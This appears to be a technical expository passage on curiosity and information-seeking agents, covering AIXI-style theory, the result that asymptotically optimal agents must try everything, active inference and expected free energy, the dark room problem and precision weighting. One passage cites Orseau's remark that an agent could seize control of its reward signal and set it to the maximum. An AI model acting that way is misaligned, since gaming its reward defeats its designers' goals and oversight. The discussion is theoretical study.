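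An entropy seeker pursues both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, while an information seeker pursues only epistemic uncertainty. A deterministic world has no aleatoric uncertainty, so the two agents behave identically in it, but in a random world they can behave differently. Suppose a robot has two buttons. One shows a picture that the robot knows is chosen at random from eight. The other lights a lamp that is always red or always green, and the robot doesn't know which. The picture has 3 bits of entropy at every press, and the lamp has 1 bit at the first press and none afterwards. An entropy seeker will keep pressing the picture button forever, while an information seeker will press the lamp button to learn the colour, because the pictures give it no information.

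*AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates approximate versions of these agents in a small grid world. A tile next to the starting square produces random observations from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find elsewhere. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped at the tile and did not explore. The information seeker ignored it, because watching the tile would not change its beliefs. The designers built this world to defeat the entropy seekers, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

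Entropy seeking is the ideal counterpart of the prediction-error rewards that practical agents use, and it has the same noisy-TV problem. Even without noise, an entropy seeker can choose uninformative actions if its probabilities don't add up to 1. The probabilities fall short of 1 under AIXI's kind of prior because some programs halt, and the missing probability corresponds to the world ending. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely worlds. Action α has a one-in-ten chance of producing a result, which would identify the world because it is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Action β has a one-in-two chance of producing a result, which is 0 in both worlds. The entropy formula values α at about 0.43 and β at 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this problem.

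Orseau also argued in the interview that an agent can fake reward but not knowledge. An agent that seizes control of its reward signal can set it to the maximum, but an agent that writes something into its environment learns nothing from reading it back, because it already knows what it wrote. The argument depends on measuring knowledge as a change in beliefs about the world. An approximate measure can lose this protection, as when Mantiuk and colleagues' version of Dreamer earned a reward called information gain for learning how each coin toss landed.

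### Predicting actions the agent does not take

Orseau and colleagues proved that the information seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this property. For example, a household robot that works like AIXI might wrongly believe that a cellar it has never visited is empty. If it expects no reward there, it may hold this belief forever, because the belief never causes a wrong prediction about the rooms it does visit.

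The same false belief is unstable in an information seeker. As long as some of the robot's hypotheses disagree about the cellar, going down has a positive expected information gain, and the robot has no other goal to outweigh it. Once the expected gain from every possible plan is close to zero, the hypotheses that still have appreciable weight must agree about what each plan would lead to, including plans the robot never carried out. The robot might then correctly predict what would happen if it took a lamp to the cellar, without ever having done so, because the remaining hypotheses describe lamps and cellars in general.

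This guarantee is the closest any of these proofs comes to complete coverage, but it applies only to what the agent can still reach, which excludes a room that has burnt down. The agent also can't distinguish two worlds that would look the same whatever it did, and the guarantee holds only in the limit. A stronger guarantee for general agents would be that by some known time they will probably be acting almost as well as possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as likely to be impossible for so large a class of environments.

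### A world with three bits in it

An agent that learns everything will run out of things to learn. How quickly this happens depends on the entropy of its prior, because the agent can't reduce its uncertainty below zero.

Suppose a chest has three drawers, and each drawer either contains a marble or is empty. The agent considers the eight possible arrangements equally likely, so the entropy of its prior is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Opening each drawer gives the agent 1 bit. After opening all three, it knows the arrangement, and every action has zero information value under the formula, so a pure information seeker might take any action.

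If the agent has poor eyesight, so that each look into a drawer gives the right answer only nine times in ten, its learning lasts longer. It gains 0.53 bits on average from the first look, 0.21 from the second and 0.12 from the third. However many times it looks, its expected gains from one drawer never add up to more than 1 bit.

The same reasoning applies to any prior with finite entropy H. The expected gains from all future observations add up to at most H, so on average there are at most H/ε steps on which the agent expects to gain more than ε bits from the next observation. If H is 3 bits, there are on average at most 300 steps on which it expects to gain more than 0.01 bits.

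The agent with two actions has a prior entropy of about 2.5 bits, of which roughly 0.17 bits remain after its failed try at step 100. The reward-seeking agent never tries again to remove this uncertainty, because it would lose half a unit of reward by trying. An information seeker would try again at some later step, and if action 1 still gave no reward, even less uncertainty would remain.

Researchers use this argument to build agents that explore for as long as necessary and then stop. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, follows an information-seeking policy whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold and otherwise maximises expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent eventually pursues smaller gains. According to Cohen and colleagues, a finite-entropy prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the agent explores less and less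 often. Inq, a related agent, explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain and also goes to zero.

A simpler schedule would fail in some computable worlds. Suppose an agent acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, and some important effect is visible only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. From step 1,024 onwards, the expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/512. An agent that hasn't found the effect by then will probably never find it, whereas an information seeker can plan to look for it at one of those steps.

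### When the supply of information has no limit

The finite-information argument fails if the agent has to learn a quantity that can take any value in a continuous range. The bias of a coin is an example. The expected gain per toss shrinks roughly as 1/(2n) nats, but the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 + … has no upper limit. It grows like half the natural logarithm of n, and in bits the total is approximately

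½ log₂ n − 0.6

for an agent that starts out considering every bias equally likely. This comes to about 2.7 bits after a hundred tosses, 6.0 after ten thousand and 9.4 after a million. After roughly 150 tosses, the coin has already supplied more information than the whole chest of drawers. A model with k such quantities to learn gains about k times as much, provided that the observations bear on all of them.

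This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, because specifying an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 exactly would take infinitely many bits, so the total was never finite. The agent can keep learning forever, but it only refines its estimate of the same number, and its model covers nothing new. It has to quadruple the number of tosses to gain each further bit, and after a million tosses of a fair coin its estimate is typically still off by about 0.0005.

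A prior over a list of separate hypotheses can also have infinite entropy if its weights fall slowly enough. Suppose an agent numbers its environments 2, 3, 4 and so on, and gives environment i a weight proportional to 1/(i (ln i)²). The weights have a finite sum, so they make a proper prior, but its entropy is infinite. Before it starts, the agent expects to be able to learn infinitely many bits.

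In any particular environment, the agent has only a finite amount to learn. If the true environment has weight w, the agent's total surprise over all time will on average exceed that of someone who knew the truth from the beginning by at most log₂(1/w) bits. This bound is about 17 bits for environment number 1,000 and about 29 for number 1,000,000. The amount to learn is infinite only when averaged over all possible environments.

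AIXI's prior also has infinite entropy, because its weights are at least a constant fraction of those of any prior that a program could compute, including the slowly falling one above. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* warns that the information-seeking value may then fail to converge for an agent that looks infinitely far ahead. If two plans would both be expected to yield infinitely many bits, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Discounting future gains, looking only a limited number of steps ahead, or choosing a prior with finite entropy solves this. An infinite-entropy prior still doesn't provide endless learning in any one world.

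### Curiosity killed the cat

The proofs so far concern how much an agent can learn, but Cohen and colleagues proved a result about what happens to an agent while it learns. They consider strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, with probability 1, such an agent's expected reward comes to match the best achievable from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit therefore only needs to do as well as is possible in the pit.

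The theorem also relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose access to it. Losing access means that after some time there is never again a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability.

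One such event is the agent's own destruction. According to the theorem, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a state in which it couldn't destroy itself even if it tried. For an agent in the real world, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because almost anyone with ordinary freedom of action could destroy themselves. They note that the term wouldn't suit a chess program.

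The main step in the proof is a lemma that such an agent must try everything. Consider any behaviour a program could specify, such as jumping off a roof, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as standing on the roof. Suppose the agent has jumped n times and will never jump again. There is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but in which one more jump leads to maximal reward for ever. The agent can't tell the two apart from its experience. It must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including this one, where never jumping again would leave it permanently short of the best reward. It must therefore jump again, and the same reasoning applies after every further jump. The No Heaven assumption ensures that the reward in the constructed environment is better than what the agent already has.

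If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. Its chance of survival goes to zero as the number of attempts grows, unless the opportunity to try again disappears first.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents, such as BayesExp, whose shortfall only has to approach zero when averaged over time. They also report that BayesExp, Inq and a third agent, which acts on environments sampled from its beliefs, try everything whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

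The theorem depends on a very demanding standard, which is to be optimal in every world that a program could simulate, including worlds where the thousandth jump off a roof leads to paradise. No sensible person tries to meet it. One of the paper's three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and realising that he could never safely find out. The simplified AIXI that stopped trying action 1 fails the standard, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable in a dangerous world. An agent that can't rule out any computable world must either leave some questions unanswered or risk losing its ability to investigate anything.

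Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. The more information the agent expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it hands over control less and less often. But Mentee may never learn about places its mentor avoids.

### Why the information seeker avoids some traps

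Orseau and colleagues state that their information seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers agents that are asymptotically optimal at collecting reward. The imagined world that forces another jump offers maximal reward, which doesn't motivate an agent that only wants information. Leike and Hutter do call knowledge seekers strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic worlds, but they measure optimality by the agent's own goal of gaining information.

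An information seeker has good reason to avoid a trap in which every observation will be the same whatever it does, because it would learn nothing there and give up everything it could have learned outside. Orseau pointed out in the interview that an agent with a slightly different goal, to be able to predict all its possible futures, might jump into a trap on purpose, because its predictions there would be perfect. Its coverage would also be complete if measured as a share of what it can still reach. An information seeker gives no value to that jump, because it gains no information by losing the ability to act.

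The avoidance applies to traps the agent can foresee. Suppose a door has a 50% chance of leading to a trap, opening it shows immediately whether it does, and 3 bits remain to be learned elsewhere. Opening the door first gains 1 bit, plus the other 3 bits if the door is safe, for an average of 2.5 bits. Opening it last gains all 4 bits, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will learn the other 3 bits first. The door is then the only source of information left, so curiosity leads the agent to open it and take the risk it had postponed.

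BayesExp and Inq explore by the same information seeking, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers them. They keep exploring until little information is left anywhere, and a door that might be a trap still offers some.

### A world bigger than the agent

All these agents can consider every computable world at once, which no real agent can do. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, under which the world is always bigger than the agent. The agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn a solution that stays good everywhere, so it should keep adapting to whatever it currently faces.

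Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, make this precise by putting the agent inside its environment. Their example environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change by simple local rules and can carry out any computation. An agent there is a finite pattern of cells. Its memory can't be larger than the part of the grid it occupies, so there are always behaviours it cannot produce.

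Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal called interactivity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given the agent's past. Interactivity is high if the agent's future is complex but its past makes that future predictable. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so in practice the agent predicts its own future observations and actions. Its reward is the difference between the prediction errors of a frozen copy and those of a copy that keeps learning. They prove that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning.

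The second half of that result follows almost directly from the definition. An agent that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy, so its score is zero. The result does not cover agents with other goals, such as the information seeker.

Their experiment shows that the reward has little to do with learning about a world. The agent observed only its own actions. A version with a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, learned to produce a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear rule could predict any short stretch of the wave, but the agent had to keep revising the rule to predict the whole wave. A version with a nonlinear network produced no predictable pattern, and its score collapsed. The successful agent kept learning by giving itself something new to learn, and there was no outside environment for its model to cover.

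A small memory has a similar effect in an ordinary world. Suppose the chest has 300 drawers and the agent can remember the contents of only three. Once it has opened three, it has to forget one drawer for each new one it opens. It can gain 1 bit per drawer for ever, even by going back to drawers it has forgotten, but it never knows the contents of more than 1% of the chest. The finite-information argument no longer applies, because it depends on the agent never forgetting.

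Replacement can still improve a model if the world has regularities. If every third drawer contains a marble, the agent could swap its three remembered drawers for that rule and predict all 300, raising its coverage from 1% to 100% with no increase in memory. But an agent with b bits of memory can be in only 2^b states, so it can hold at most 2^b different models, and this kind of improvement must also end unless its capacity grows. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, wider linear networks scored slightly higher on interactivity, and deeper ones scored much higher.

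## How active inference produces information seeking

The agents described so far seek information because a designer gave them that goal, either alone or as a bonus on top of a task reward. The larger claim of active inference is that any agent able to keep itself going in a changing world will seek information. In this theory, each plan gets a single score, called expected free energy. A plan scores well if it is likely to bring about what the agent prefers or to teach the agent something. Expected free energy extends an older quantity, variational free energy, which concerns observations the agent has already made.

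### Variational free energy

Both quantities belong to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how living things persist. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that a creature has to keep its sensations within a range it can survive. A human body, for example, has to stay near 37 °C. If the creature's model gives a high probability to sensations in the survivable range, staying alive amounts to avoiding improbable sensations.

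The surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the agent's model gave it. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, point out that the agent has no access to the true probability. Even the model's own figure is hard to compute, because the agent would have to add up every hidden state of the world that could have caused o. It therefore keeps an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state s and adjusts that belief to lower the variational free energy:

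F = E_Q[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

E_Q is the average over states, weighted by the belief Q, and P(o, s) is the model's joint probability of the state and the observation. F is never lower than the surprise, and equals it when Q is the belief that Bayes' rule gives.

Suppose the household robot thinks it equally likely that a resident is at home or out. A light is on 80% of the time when the resident is at home and 20% of the time otherwise. The robot sees a light. This observation had a probability of 0.5, so its surprise is 0.69 nats. If the robot still thinks the chances are even, F is 0.92. If it raises the probability that the resident is at home to 80%, F falls to 0.69, and no other belief gives a lower value.

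F is the sum of complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is the KL divergence between the new belief and the old one, here 0.19 nats. Inaccuracy measures how badly the new belief explains the light, here 0.50. Complexity is also the robot's information gain, so this term of F increases as the robot learns more. The robot changes its belief only because the new one explains the light better, which lowers inaccuracy by more than complexity rises.

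### Two ways to split expected free energy

To choose a plan π, an agent has to score observations it has not yet made. Active inference writes the agent's wishes as a probability distribution P*(o), which is high for the observations it prefers. The expected free energy of a plan is then

G(π) = −E[ln P*(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

where the averages are over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan. Lower is better. The first term is small when the plan is likely to lead to preferred outcomes. The second subtracts the expected information gain about the hidden state, and this is the plan's epistemic value. It is the quantity that some of the curiosity rewards discussed earlier estimate.

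The same number can be split differently:

G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P*(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term is risk, the distance between the outcomes the agent expects and those it prefers. The second is ambiguity, the average entropy of the observation when the state is known. The two versions agree exactly if the preferences concern observations and the agent updates its beliefs correctly. Da Costa and colleagues also define risk over hidden states, which is at least as large as risk over observations.

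In a numerical example, a maze has a left arm and a right arm, each with a food dispenser. The dispenser releases food on 75% of visits in the good arm and 25% in the bad one. The agent thinks each arm is equally likely to be the good one. A sign at the junction always points to the good arm. For its next move, the agent can either read the sign or enter the left arm. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.4 to getting food and 0.2 each to an empty dispenser, a sign pointing left and a sign pointing right.

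| In nats | Read the sign | Enter the left arm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in preferences, −E[ln P*(o)] | 1.61 | 1.26 |
| Information gain | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| **Expected free energy** | **0.92** | **1.13** |
| Risk | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.56 |

Visiting an arm is better for getting food, but the agent reads the sign because it shows which arm is good, while a single visit to a dispenser gives little information about that. In the second split, the agent prefers the sign because each state determines exactly what the sign will show, whereas a dispenser may or may not release food in either arm.

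Information gain equals the entropy of the expected observations minus the ambiguity. Risk contains that entropy with its sign reversed, so it measures more than how well a plan serves the agent's preferences.

Da Costa and colleagues convert the scores into probabilities by calculating e^(−G) for each plan and rescaling. This gives 55% for the sign and 45% for the arm, and the agent takes the more probable action. A precision parameter that multiplies G can make the difference between the two probabilities larger or smaller.

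### When the agent stops checking

Suppose the agent wants food much more, with a preference of 0.7 for food and 0.1 for each of the other outcomes. The sign still offers 0.69 nats of information, but its score rises to 1.61 and the arm's to 1.20, so the agent goes straight to the arm, which has the lower score. The agent switches from the sign to the arm when it prefers food to each other outcome by a factor of about 3.

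A confident belief has the same effect. With the original preferences and a 95% belief that the left arm is good, reading the sign would gain only 0.20 nats. The agent chooses the left arm because it has the lower score, 1.08 against 1.41 for the sign. It stops consulting the sign once it is about 77% sure which arm is good, although it would still be wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

An agent with strong preferences skips the sign here because it scores only its next move, and reading takes the place of eating. Suppose instead that it can read the sign and still visit one dispenser. Reading raises its chance of food from 50% to 75%, which is worth more the more it wants food. But the agent counts this benefit only if it takes into account that it will choose a dispenser after reading. If it compares only fixed sequences of moves, "sign, then left" gives food half the time, just as "left"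 does.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) compares simulated planners with and without information terms. In the first maze, a cue reveals which of two arms has the reward, and the agent has time to visit the cue and still reach the arm. Over 200 episodes, all three planners with information terms always visited the cue and found the reward. Two planners without those terms never visited the cue, and they found the reward 48% and 52% of the time.

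The second maze was harder because movements could fail at random, visiting the cue used up a step, and the agent could settle for a smaller, safe reward. A standard active-inference planner that scored fixed sequences of actions visited the cue in 66% of episodes and reached the best outcome in 61%. Nuijten and colleagues' planner, which could adapt its actions to new observations, did both in every episode.

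The comparison does not show that an agent needs an information term to visit a cue, because the two planners without one also could not foresee that the cue would change their beliefs. A planner that maximised only its reward, but considered how each reading would change its later choice, would also go to the cue in the first maze because that doubles its chance of success. In Nuijten and colleagues' third task, the agent had to find a key and open a door while seeing only nine squares, and it could find what it needed on the way. The planner with information terms and one of the two planners without them each succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes. The other planner without them succeeded in only 4%, which Nuijten and colleagues attribute to its lack of a correction for planning over several steps.

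### The dark room

If an agent exists to avoid surprise, one might expect it to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only tried to minimise its prediction errors. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) revived this objection to predictive processing, the family of theories in which the mind's central aim is to minimise prediction error. They argue that an agent could "hack" this aim by moving somewhere predictable where nothing happens.

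The usual answer is that surprise depends on the model. *The Problems with Prediction* explains that the least surprising place for an animal is the environment it already expects. A human model predicts food, warmth and other people, so a week alone in the dark would be full of surprises. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark describe goals as predictions with high precision. Some, such as those about the state of the body, are innate. People acquire others by repeating an action or by taking on the expectations of parents and peers. Someone who predicts a full stomach but finds it empty has a prediction error, which they can remove by eating.

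This explains why a hungry animal leaves the room, but *The Problems with Prediction* warns that it could make the theory trivial. If a theorist may credit an agent with whatever expectations fit its behaviour, no behaviour could count against the theory. Klein makes a related point in another reply. A theory of grammar can fit all the right sentences and still be wrong about how language works. Likewise, a theory of motivation must do more than fit behaviour. It has to describe a process that a brain with limited space, speed and energy could carry out.

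Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) say instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent minimising expected free energy will take curious actions that lead it out of the dark room. The formula supports this under some conditions. Suppose an agent in the dark doesn't know which of four equally likely rooms it is in, and switching on the light would show it. If it has no preference between darkness and any of the four sights, staying in the dark has an expected free energy of 1.61 and switching on the light 0.22, so it switches on the light. Once it knows the room, both options score 1.61, and curiosity gives it no further reason to prefer the light. If it prefers darkness strongly enough, for example with a preferred probability of 0.6 for darkness and 0.1 for each sight, it never switches on the light, because darkness scores 0.51 and the light 0.92.

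Curiosity of this kind can lead an agent out of a dark room while there is something to learn, but after that the agent needs other preferences. Sun and Firestone had already argued that people also leave dark rooms for reasons other than useful exploration. People dance, give to charity, read poetry and ride roller coasters for the thrill of being surprised. A tenth ride on the same roller coaster gives hardly any information about the track. A theorist can add the thrill to P*(o), but this assumes the desire without explaining it, which brings back the worry about triviality.

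Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describes the shared answer as a claim that agents predict favourable outcomes. But people also predict bad outcomes with great confidence. A patient who is certain that the dentist will hurt her does not act to make that prediction come true. Expected free energy can describe her case because it has one distribution for what she expects and another for what she prefers. However, this separates wanting from predicting, and much of the original theory's appeal was that it needed only prediction.

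### Does curiosity follow from the principle?

The curiosity-based answer to the dark-room problem works only if agents minimise expected free energy. Three of the four people who gave that answer, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, questioned this assumption in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). The usual argument, as they set it out, is that everything about an organism, including how it chooses plans, changes to minimise free energy, so the only consistent belief it can have about its own plans is that they will minimise free energy in the future. The argument assumes there is one obvious way to define the free energy of a future that hasn't happened, but they found more than one.

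They argue that the most natural candidate is what they call the free energy of the future:

E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P*(o, s)]

where P*(o, s) is a version of the agent's model that favours the outcomes it wants. Expected free energy has the same form except that the first term is ln Q(s | π), the belief before the observation, instead of ln Q(s | o), the belief after it. That one change makes the difference between the two quantities exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in expected free energy "by construction", and that extending variational free energy into the future does not require an agent to explore.

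They also say that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would explore as little as possible, because information gain increases this quantity, as it does variational free energy. This may be too strong, because if the agent updates its beliefs correctly, the information gain term cancels out and the formula reduces to −E[ln P*(o)], which neither rewards nor penalises information. In the maze with the sign, this comes to 1.61 for reading the sign and 1.26 for going to the left arm. The agent goes to the arm because it prefers food and places no value on the sign's information in itself.

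Millidge and colleagues proposed a third quantity, the free energy of the expected future. It measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants. It contains the same information term as expected free energy, but it also rewards unpredictable observations. For the maze it equals the risk, 0.92 for the sign and 0.57 for the arm, so the agent enters the arm without reading the sign. The agent therefore behaves differently in the same maze, with the same preferences, depending on which of the three quantities it minimises. An agent that minimised the free energy of the expected future could also be drawn to a noisy television, if it had no strong preference about what was on.

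Defenders of expected free energy derive it from physics. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) shows that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of an agent's future internal states and actions. Millidge and colleagues found that it is generally a lower bound on the expected surprise of future observations, so minimising it need not make those observations less surprising. The two results are compatible because they bound different quantities. According to Da Costa and colleagues, the derivation applies to systems that settle into a steady state, return to it after a disturbance, and have a boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Such systems will most probably take the courses of action with the lowest expected free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) also treats expected free energy as a nearly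 universal objective for identifying an agent's most likely path.

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) repeats that the form of expected free energy comes from this physics, and adds that planning emerges when an agent is given a prior that favours paths with low expected free energy. For a robot, an engineer decides whether to include such a prior. The physical argument could justify the prior for an animal if animals meet the conditions, but it describes how such systems tend to behave and does not oblige a designer to build such a system.

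In 2026, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries derived planning from variational free energy alone, as the principle would require, but only after adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. One of these priors assigns higher probability to observations that would teach the agent more. Minimising variational free energy on the enlarged model is then equivalent to minimising expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. Their planners without these priors never visited the cue.

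Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrote the same objective as ordinary variational free energy plus a few entropy terms. Without these terms, it reduces to a known control method that has no drive to seek information. They describe the choice of terms as one of three modelling choices, along with the model itself and which variables the agent controls, infers or observes. They also found that information terms alone do not produce proper planning, because the agent needs another correction to stop it from assuming that chance events will go its way.

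*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) argues against putting curiosity in the agent's beliefs at all, because a desired result of planning should not count as something the agent already knows. It treats information seeking as a constraint on plans instead. The constraint has no effect on plans that already satisfy it, whereas an epistemic prior always has the same weight.

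Including the information term is currently a choice. The physical derivation gives a reason for choosing it, but agents with other objectives can also minimise a free energy. Millidge and colleagues left open which quantity, if any, the principle requires. The 2026 derivations show what a designer has to add to get curiosity, but they don't settle that question.

### Learning within a fixed list

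Information can be about hidden states or the model's parameters, which are the numbers that relate states to observations and to one another. In the maze, the identity of the good arm is a hidden state, and the 75% rate of its dispenser is a parameter. Da Costa and colleagues call the expected information about states salience and the expected information about parameters novelty. An agent that knows which arm is good but not how often its dispenser works has no reason to read the sign, but visiting the arm has novelty because the agent can learn about the rate there.

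An agent seeks information about both the state of the world and the parameters of its model only if its objective includes both. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists them as separate terms alongside preferred outcomes. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) gives the agent separate epistemic priors for parameters that govern observations and those that govern movement. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues tested planners in three grid worlds, in some of which a sensing action was useful only for its novelty, meaning what it could teach the agent about parameters. An earlier method they had used missed those actions but found sensing actions that changed what the agent could observe. An agent using that method would check where things are without trying to find out how they work.

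Both kinds of information gain shrink as the agent learns. The gain about states is limited, like the information in the chest of drawers, and is at most 0.69 nats for two arms. The gain about parameters lasts longer. In Da Costa and colleagues' scheme, the agent learns parameters by adding to a count each time a state and an observation occur together, so the novelty of visiting the dispenser fades just as the information from tossing a coin of unknown bias does. Because the counts only grow, the agent becomes more and more confident, which Da Costa and colleagues consider fine as long as the environment's structure remains fairly constant.

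In these models the list of states is fixed from the start. Da Costa and colleagues define a finite set of states and a finite set of observations. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) does the same for an agent that begins with no knowledge of how states follow one another or what observations they produce. The agent learns the numbers in its tables but never adds a state. Epistemic value therefore always rewards sharpening the agent's estimates. If the list already contains places the agent hasn't visited, epistemic value can also widen coverage by leading the agent there, because their parameters are unknown. It can't add a place or cause that the list leaves out.

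The limit can even lead an agent to ignore a source of the information it lacks. Suppose the sign points to the good arm on weekdays and to the bad arm at weekends, and the agent's model has no variable for the day of the week. With enough visits the agent will learn, correctly, that the sign is right five times in seven. Reading the sign then gives it only 0.09 nats, less than the 0.13 it gets from entering an arm. Reading the sign scores 1.51 against the arm's 1.13, so the agent stops reading it. If its model included the day and it knew what day it was, the sign would give it the full 0.69 nats.

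When an agent's model lacks a variable, the missing cause looks like ambiguity to the agent, and minimising expected free energy steers it away from ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues say the model's list of variables is revised by structure learning, a separate and slower process that compares whole models by how well they account for the evidence. They wrote in 2020 that no one had yet worked out a complete set of mechanisms for this process, though later active-inference models do add states.

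## How precision weighting steers attention and learning

The agent that stopped reading the sign treated it as an unreliable signal. Active inference measures a signal's reliability by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If a thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of half a degree, their variance is 0.25 and the precision is 4. Precision controls how far an observation changes an agent's beliefs, so it limits what the agent can learn wherever its curiosity takes it.

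### Combining a belief with an observation

Suppose the household robot believes that the study is at 20 °C, and its thermometer reads 25 °C. If the uncertainty about both follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

new belief = old belief + [π_o / (π_p + π_o)] × (observation − old belief)

Here π_p is the precision of the prior belief and π_o is the precision of the observation. The last bracket is the prediction error, and the fraction before it is the share of that error the robot uses to update its belief.

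Let the prior precision be 1. If the thermometer has a precision of 4, the belief moves 4/5, or 80%, of the way to the data, to 24 °C. If its precision is 0.25, the belief moves 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the way, to 21 °C. The precisions add, so the new belief has a precision of 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. The prediction error is 5 °C in both cases, but the information gain is 8.4 nats with the good thermometer and 0.5 with the poor one. Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics*, also point out that errors of equal size can have different effects depending on precision. Their review found that robotics researchers had paid little attention to precision weighting.

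Because precisions add up, each new reading changes the belief less. After a hundred readings from the good thermometer, the robot's belief has a precision of 401, and the next reading moves it only 1% of the way to the measured value. If the boiler then fails and the study cools by ten degrees, the first cold reading lowers the robot's estimate by only a tenth of a degree.

If the temperature of a room never changed, a robot would be right to learn less from each new reading. In *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2017) separate noise in the senses from volatility, which is uncertainty about how the world changes over time. A robot that expects the temperature to drift lowers the precision of its own belief between readings. If it expects a drift variance of 0.25 between readings, each reading will move its belief at least 62% of the way to the measured value,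 however many readings it has already taken. Engineers call this share the Kalman gain. Whether the robot keeps learning about the room therefore depends on how changeable it thinks the room is.

### Learning how far to trust a signal

*Bayesian theories of consciousness* (2021), a review, points out that an agent has to infer these precisions from its data and track the precision of its predictions separately from that of its senses. Ransom and Fazelpour (2020), in *The Many Faces of Attention*, explain that people learn from experience how much noise to expect in each setting. For example, someone listening to a friend's story can trust their ears more in a deserted café than at a noisy party.

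The most obvious evidence of a sensor's precision is the size of past errors. On average, the squared prediction error equals the variance of the belief plus the variance of the sensor. If the robot's belief has a variance of 1 and its squared errors average 5, it can conclude that the thermometer has a variance of 4. But the errors would be just as large if the thermometer were good and the robot were too sure of its own belief. The order of the errors helps to distinguish these cases, because noise scatters readings on both sides of the true temperature, whereas a real change shifts them in the same direction repeatedly.

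Both kinds of mistake increase the robot's error. If the robot treats the poor thermometer as a good one, it responds too strongly to noise, and its expected squared error after one reading is 2.6. The error would be 0.8 with the right weight and 1 if the robot ignored the thermometer. If it treats the good thermometer as a poor one, it learns too little from the reading, and its expected squared error is 0.65 instead of 0.2.

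### Senses, expectations and plans

Novicky, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Bistable perception, precision and neuromodulation*, simulate how people see a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to face first one way and then the other. Their model uses separate precisions for the senses, expectations about how the world changes, and the choice of plans. Because the model has a list of possible states instead of a bell curve, the agent raises each probability to the power of the precision and rescales. A high precision makes the most likely outcome almost certain, and a precision near zero makes all outcomes nearly equally likely.

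At a sensory precision of 1, seeing a light raised the robot's belief that a resident was at home from 50% to 80%. The same light would have raised it to 94% at a precision of 2, but only to 67% at a precision of 0.5.

The more precise an agent's prior beliefs are, the less new evidence changes them. Suppose the robot knew that the resident was at home an hour ago, and now the window is dark. If it was 95% sure that someone at home would still be there an hour later, the dark window lowers its belief that the resident is in to 83%, but if it was only 60% sure, that belief falls to 27%.

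The third precision, γ, multiplies expected free energy. In the maze, raising γ from 1 to 10 increases the probability that the agent reads the sign from 55% to 90%. When the agent wants food much more, the same change reduces that probability from 40% to 2%. Higher γ, or greater confidence in plans, strengthens whichever tendency the agent already has, so it can increase information seeking or almost eliminate it.

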